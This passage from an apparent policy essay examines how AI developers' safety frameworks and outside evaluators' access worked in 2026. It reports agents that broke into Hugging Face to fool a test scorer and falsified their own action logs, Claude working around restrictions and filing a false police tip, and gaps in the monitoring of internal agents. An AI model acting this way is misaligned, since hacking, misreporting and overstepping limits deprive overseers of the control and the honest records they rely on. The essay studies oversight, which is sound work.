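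These pauses are the best evidence that a company will make real sacrifices to follow its own rules, but it is less clear that OpenAI kept its exact promise. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In that July article, experts were already asking whether OpenAI had crossed that threshold. In August the company described its evidence about Astra as preliminary and continued some of the model's training and testing under stricter security. Whether that counts as a halt depends on how one interprets the promise, which OpenAI did for itself.

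Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners in the spring instead of pausing, and in June it released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards, to the public. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for a time, but this cost it less than shelving the model would have. The February policy did not specifically require the restriction, because Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its list of catastrophic risks.

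When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic may have been right, since the two companies had different models and security, but only Anthropic and the few outsiders it gave access to could check.

### Learning or competition

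Companies usually say they change their rules because they have learned something, and for several changes this is convincing. Anthropic found that reassessing models every three months left its staff too little time to do the work thoroughly. It also found its thresholds much vaguer than it had expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic (2026) could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended.

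Anthropic had also learned that its old rules might become impossible to follow. It cited a RAND report which said that security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Under the original policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not build the required safeguards. It saw this problem as a reason to change the rule only because it also believed that its rivals would carry on. Even on Anthropic's own account, therefore, learning alone does not explain why it changed its promise to pause.

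Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the public would be worse off if careful companies fell behind. A company that cared only about profit could make the same argument and would make the same change, so outsiders cannot tell from the policy's text whether Anthropic acted out of greed or concern for the public. Political action is slightly better evidence of a company's motives, because a company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals should want a law that binds them all. In early 2026 Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its reasoning implied it should. Amodei's essay in November narrowed that gap by calling for binding law.

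OpenAI's pauses are hard to explain by competition alone, since it stopped some of its most valuable work while its closest rival said it saw no need to. But the Hugging Face break-in had already embarrassed OpenAI publicly, and another incident could have harmed it more than losing two weeks of training. This fits the theory that a company will slow down alone once the danger to itself is large enough. It also suggests that companies respond better to failures that have already happened than to thresholds they set in advance.

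Law is a third reason for change. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California and the European Union, and Anthropic has one as well. A company can therefore loosen its voluntary policy while its legal one stays the same, so researchers need to track both.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate learning from competition:

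- **Which rules change.** A company that is only learning should sometimes discover that a rule was too weak, including rules that delay its products. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds and reports, but most of what it removed would have cost time or money.
- **When they change.** Competition would explain a rule that weakens just before it starts to bind. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the month it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that insider theft mattered little to the dangers in question, which is plausible, but the timing would fit either explanation.
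- **What a leader does.** Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead. If it ever holds such a lead and releases the model without a strong safety argument, fear of falling behind will not explain the decision.
- **What happens when rivals are bound too.** If a law or an enforceable agreement made every developer meet the same standard, companies that had weakened their rules only because of competition should be willing to restore them.

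One company's revisions are too few for a statistical test. Researchers could instead date every change made by all the developers with published frameworks and compare those dates with rivals' releases. People who do not know which company made each change would judge whether it made the rules stricter or looser. This method would still miss cases where a company kept a rule's wording but interpreted it more loosely.

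The most direct evidence of why a company changed its policy is inside the company, in drafts of the policy, the safety staff's advice, and the test results and release dates that executives had when they decided. If the safety team asked for a change before a rival's launch made it convenient, the case that the company changed its policy because of what it had learned would be much stronger. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the company had good reasons to change them.

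## Where outsiders checked a company's own risk assessment

Outsiders have occasionally seen enough of a developer's internal data to assess a risk themselves and compare their conclusion with the company's. METR made the most thorough check of this kind at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. If AI helps build new models, they can arrive sooner, and the company has less time to find out whether each one is safe.

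METR published the results on November 5 in two parts. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the speed-up, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers what Anthropic had written about it in August. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold that the company did not believe it had reached.

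### Eleven weeks of internal data

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained them, figures for computing power and staff numbers, and its own analyses of the question. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic held back relevant information, according to the long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

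METR's main measurement used an index that Anthropic compiles from its models' benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The estimate depended on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model had given an earlier estimate of about 1.7, and Mowshowitz credited the newest internal models with the rise to 1.9. Mowshowitz added that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. An outsider who tested only released products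 could therefore have missed the acceleration, however good the tests were.

METR's overall judgement was less precise than the index. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear whether a model has succeeded. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted.

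The speed-up was harder to explain than to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI.

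Staff surveys support the same conclusion, but only weakly. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found such reports difficult to interpret, and a gain of that size might not speed up the whole company much. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments, doing the rest 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.85 times as fast.

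METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more detailed information arrived. This is a good argument for giving evaluators time as well as data, since a team that stopped after the first batch of information might have published a different conclusion.

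METR relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who met its staff often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Its conclusions were still less reassuring than Anthropic's public report, although such close contact could lead evaluators to adopt a company's point of view. Mowshowitz reported that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming its own fears.

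### The difference between 1.97 and 2

Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explained that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Those precautions would be due once the threshold was crossed, but the company would not have to stop work.

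The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

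The public wording was defensible as a best guess, because a company that thinks 1.97 is probably too high can honestly write "not yet". But readers could not tell whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, a difference that greatly affects how urgent the situation is. The theory of cheap talk predicts that a company's word is least reliable on fine distinctions like this one, and Anthropic need not have meant to mislead anyone. To correct the impression, METR needed to read the private version rather than run better tests.

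METR's agreement that the risk was low applies to the models Anthropic had on July 15. Anthropic could have crossed the threshold by then even if the risk was low, because the threshold is meant to be an early warning. After reading her colleagues' assessment in November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Part of the disagreement could come from what counts towards the threshold. If Anthropic's pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, then AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives about 1.2 to 2.6. METR could judge how close the company was to the threshold, but Anthropic defines it. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

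In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated research. METR then published an updated review that took account of Anthropic's planned changes to the report. An outside review can therefore improve a company's reasoning even when nobody has the power to reject the company's assessment.

### What Anthropic redacted

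METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

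The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. Rodriguez noted METR's admission that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second team could therefore have disagreed after reading the same material, and outsiders cannot check whether it would.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced his reply in full. McCandlish wrote that METR had been completely independent and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a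 roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

The second reason is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor, including the careless ones. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's profits, and readers cannot tell which passages the company removed for which reason. The danger of helping rivals also does not explain why nobody else should see the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

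Anthropic made no redactions to another METR review of the same risk report, though it could have vetoed publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by acting against its intentions. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but altered none of their conclusions.

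This does not show that Anthropic was more open about misalignment than about the pace of its research. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could look for gaps in Anthropic's argument but had no separate data to test it with. Their draft probably also contained much less that a competitor would want to read.

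### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at the company for a total of six days. OpenAI did not pay them. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They published their findings on August 26.

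The break-in grew out of a hacking test OpenAI was running on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that scored the test, so they could fool it into passing them. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway.

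Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were aimed at the scoring program, and there was no sign that they were meant to deceive people. But outside evaluators rely on such transcripts to learn what happened, so a company could give them everything it had and the record could still be false.

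The investigation dealt mostly with July 7 to 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its plans to prevent a repeat. The outsiders could therefore explain a great deal about how the agents behaved, but they did not assess whether OpenAI had been careless or whether its remedies would work, which are the questions on which a company's own account deserves the least trust.

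Like Anthropic, OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the findings. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they had noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. Readers can therefore trust that the main findings survived, but they cannot see how the draft presented them.

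OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In it, the company said that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and that work by METR and Redwood had informed its analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The two accounts are only partly independent where they agree, because OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work.

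OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, so a rule requiring outside tests before public release would not have covered it.

METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar cases. This access would help explain why the agents were so willing to cheat, which transcripts alone may not reveal. METR reported in October 2026 that, in a separate exercise, it had found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

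### Problems that companies found late

An outside investigation can begin only after someone notices a problem. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, according to the company's account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

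In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The police had received the tip but had no obvious reason to connect it with an AI company's tests. Anthropic had the records that would have explained it but did not notice at first. An evaluator who examined Anthropic's risk assessment in August would have missed the incident unless they had also searched those records. Anthropic itself did not yet know what it had missed, so this gap was different from a disagreement over how to interpret evidence.

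Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons, and first deployed models with those safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters did not run on chats with contractors, about 133 million in all, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its August risk report, but most news coverage led with the company's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

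These disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, because it could probably have withheld some of them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the August report as a whole. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and would not have expected Anthropic to admit them all. But his reassurance depended on the company not having silently left out the worst. To check that, an outsider would have to search Anthropic's records for incidents the company had not mentioned.

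The delays also limit what an agreed risk rating can mean. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the contractor chats, the company would have sincerely but wrongly believed for most of a year that its filters were working. If some staff did know, either the information did not reach the people who judged the risk, or those people did not act on it. An outside evaluator would need to find out which of these happened, because better monitoring would fix the problem only if nobody knew.

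### When outsiders agreed with the company

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave strong support to OpenAI's own risk assessment. OpenAI had rated its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. The institute tested both on a simulated company network that it had built with no deliberate way in. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, describes how each model took over the network unaided in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

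The institute said that the result supported the "Critical" rating, but the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows that the models can carry out a very difficult attack, but not that they could do so against a company that was watching for intruders.

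Outside testers can more easily confirm a company's judgment that a model is dangerous than a judgment that it is safe. A single successful break-in proves that the model can break in, but if it fails a hundred times, the testers might just not have known how to get the best out of it. OpenAI also had little reason to exaggerate the danger, which had already led it to pause some training. The company might benefit from a reputation for building very powerful models, but the institute's tests make it unlikely that OpenAI exaggerated the rating.

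METR's agreement with Anthropic about the July models matters more for the credibility of self-regulation, because Anthropic had an interest in finding that the risk was low. METR saw the private evidence and reached the same conclusion, though it criticised how Anthropic had presented that evidence. METR's conclusion is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but nobody can confirm it by repeating a test, which is possible with the institute's network.

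In March 2026 METR reviewed a different Anthropic document, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic again revised the document during the process, and METR reviewed the new version. Overall, METR's findings on Anthropic have been mixed. In May it found one of the company's arguments inadequate, and in November it accepted the conclusion about catastrophe but questioned the one about the threshold.

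### Which companies get checked

Companies agreed to most of these checks and usually chose who carried them out, so the published record could make the industry look better than it is.

Suppose half of 200 risk assessments are sound. Outside reviewers would endorse 90 of the 100 sound ones and 20 of the 100 unsound ones. If every company has to accept a review, reviewers endorse 55% of the assessments. If companies with unsound assessments know it and refuse three reviews in four, reviewers see only 125 assessments and endorse 95 of them, or 76%.

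In this example, about 95% of the endorsed assessments are sound when participation is voluntary, compared with 82% when every company has to take part. That good record doesn't extend to the companies nobody checked, since all 75 of the missing assessments are unsound. The effect would be weaker in practice because real companies don't always know when their own reasoning is bad.

Choosing a lenient reviewer does more damage because it also makes endorsements less reliable. If reviewers endorsed 60 of the 100 unsound assessments instead of 20, only 60% of endorsed assessments would be sound, even if every company took part.

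Anthropic invited METR back after the critical review in May, which is some evidence that it did not choose METR for leniency. McCandlish also wrote that the company had started the work on acceleration because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so it seems to have asked METR to examine a problem it already suspected. But Anthropic may not have seen the main finding as bad news. It was preparing to sell shares that month, and investors might well have welcomed independent evidence that its models were improving twice as fast as a year before.

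METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its assessments. But it depends on the companies for access, and it says they have also given it free use of their models for its research and engineering. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful. METR has published criticisms anyway, though it might have written something different if its access were guaranteed.

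Refusals are the hardest part of the problem to study because they usually leave no public record. If a developer declines a review, or agrees only to terms that the evaluator cannot accept, outsiders may never learn that anyone proposed one. They then can't distinguish that developer from one that was never asked. According to the unravelling argument, outsiders should treat a company's silence as a bad sign, but they can't do so fairly without knowing whether the company had the chance to take part.

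METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers more of the industry than any of the other checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from redactions it noted in the text. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July, did not take part, so the report gives the public no reason for confidence in the agents they use.

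## What access evaluators have been given inside AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as its employees. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* described this as the first step of the plan in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. No law required either promise, so the arrangements that followed show how much access companies will give when they set the terms.

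A reviewer who reads a risk report can find gaps in its argument. An evaluator inside the company can also ask the engineer who ran a test what went wrong with it, or come across a test that the report left out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

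Under that partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it said pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

### The dispute over publication

OpenAI had already tried a small version over the summer. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could use internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

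OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently tell readers that it had done so. This is a serious restriction because readers can't distinguish an edited summary from a complete one, so they don't know when to treat its conclusion with caution. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

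On September 22 OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how the assessors should work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers often give software companies the same grace period. The delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but much less for a finding that a company broke a safety promise, because nobody can exploit that finding.

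In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. In a follow-up story carried by CNA, one unnamed person said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Another person said the information a company considers its most valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is.

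METR made its own proposal on October 14. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

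Anthropic does not share the architecture with the evaluators because they may also work with other companies, Clubic reported, though Anthropic will generally try to share relevant details after an internal review. METR also keeps the team's work separate from its other projects, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on something else cannot see that work.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated story, quoted METR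 as saying that its report would describe the limits on its work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. Evaluators need that information to judge how fast a company's models are improving. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence on that question from METR's November report, although METR had begun the work in August, before Anthropic announced these terms.

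METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
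- **Third tier.** Evaluators have similar publication rights to the second tier, plus employee-like access.

A favourable review from the first tier should carry less weight than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. It admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and let it in voluntarily.

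Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with banks counted against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He warned that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", so the team would have to leave some of the material unread.

AI can help evaluators read transcripts, but not yet reliably. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so many transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

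### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. It said they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). But each organisation has a separate, fairly narrow job.

Apollo Research, which tests models for behaviour such as deception, is sending six people for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Apollo will assess four claims:

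- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose what to investigate within the access OpenAI has agreed to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. The two have also tentatively agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

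Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). From early December, its staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

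Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a model is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

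Apollo's staff can suggest OpenAI employees to talk to, but may talk only to those the company has approved. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches them, they have to involve the company before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wanted to raise a problem in private would therefore have to let the company know first, which could deter those with the most to report.

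Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from these conversations. Suppose an engineer says a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this attestation) or if Apollo can verify it independently, for example from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the records are unclear, Apollo can say OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

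The rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour would be unfair to the company. But it gives OpenAI the most control over problems that nobody wrote down. Readers may treat a refusal as a bad sign, as the unravelling argument suggests they should, but they won't know whether OpenAI was hiding a failure or protecting a secret.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because they might be unfavourable. Apollo's reports cannot be redacted for that reason either, but redactions can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

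Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal prototype, it could not tell the public.

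The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. The committee is separate from management, but the final appeal is still within the organisation being assessed.

Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for, with OpenAI's answers. Because any refusals will be public, OpenAI may be more reluctant to refuse without a good reason.

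| Term | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Apollo: subversion. METR: one large training run, with a monitoring test to follow. Transluce: alignment evaluations. Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training |
| Staff contact | Employees can share information as they would with a colleague, outside the closed subjects | Apollo: only employees OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI agrees to others |
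| Publication | No veto | Apollo needs attestation or its own proof to use what employees say. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential or non-public information; Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Payment | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
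| Duration | Began by October 15, 2026 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

The comparison does not favour Anthropic on every point. OpenAI has opened several specific questions to specialists, and a narrow investigation can go deeper than a broad one. Transluce can also publish without the approval that SecureBio needs at Anthropic. But METR's freedom at Anthropic to follow a problem wherever it leads is a big advantage, because companies have repeatedly failed to notice their own incidents for months. An evaluator who may examine only agreed claims could easily miss a problem that nobody at the company had noticed.

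### Google, Meta and xAI

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord. However, the Accord does not require outside evaluators to work inside the company or see what its employees see.

Google and Meta gave outsiders some internal access before the Accord. For METR's pilot in February and March 2026, both companies and the other participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public version.

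xAI stayed out of that pilot, but METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists it among the companies that have provided access to models and free use of them. This lets METR run its own tests. It is much less than employee-like access, which would also let evaluators look through internal records and question staff.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI's November terms fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. The lack of Slack access is a significant gap because informal messages can show doubts that never reach a finished document.

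Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could approve members of the research teams, choose which OpenAI staff they spoke to and set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. Some screening is also reasonable. Transluce said OpenAI could check Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, which any company would want to do before showing outsiders its unreleased models.

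Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its statement is stronger evidence than the critics' complaints, because Transluce knows the terms of its access and has good reason to protect its relationship with OpenAI.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

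The lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised. Anthropic had noted the same lack of standards in September, and a month later it gave METR much broader access. There is good reason to start a new programme small and then expand it. The planned follow-up with Transluce in 2027 will help show whether OpenAI expands access.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted a passage in which OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought the new terms plausibly met the Accord but clearly did not meet Altman's pledge, which the announcement did not mention. He was still glad that OpenAI had let in credible evaluators without being forced to. The Accord commits companies to much less than Altman offered, so a company that measures itself against the Accord can keep its formal commitment while dropping the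 more demanding one.

### Three dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

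Korbak, Wang and Balesni have all linked their dismissals to their work with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that they had acted within its working norms at the time, and they denied being the source of a leak to the press. They feared that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to say, and that this would weaken outside scrutiny.

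Outsiders cannot tell whether the three or OpenAI are right about the reason for the dismissals, and both sides have an interest in the dispute. Whatever the reason, if staff believe that talking to evaluators could get them fired, they will say less, even to evaluators the company has approved. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating clearly what employees may discuss and with whom.

Korbak later wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Korbak believes Altman's pledge was an "overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly.

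### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

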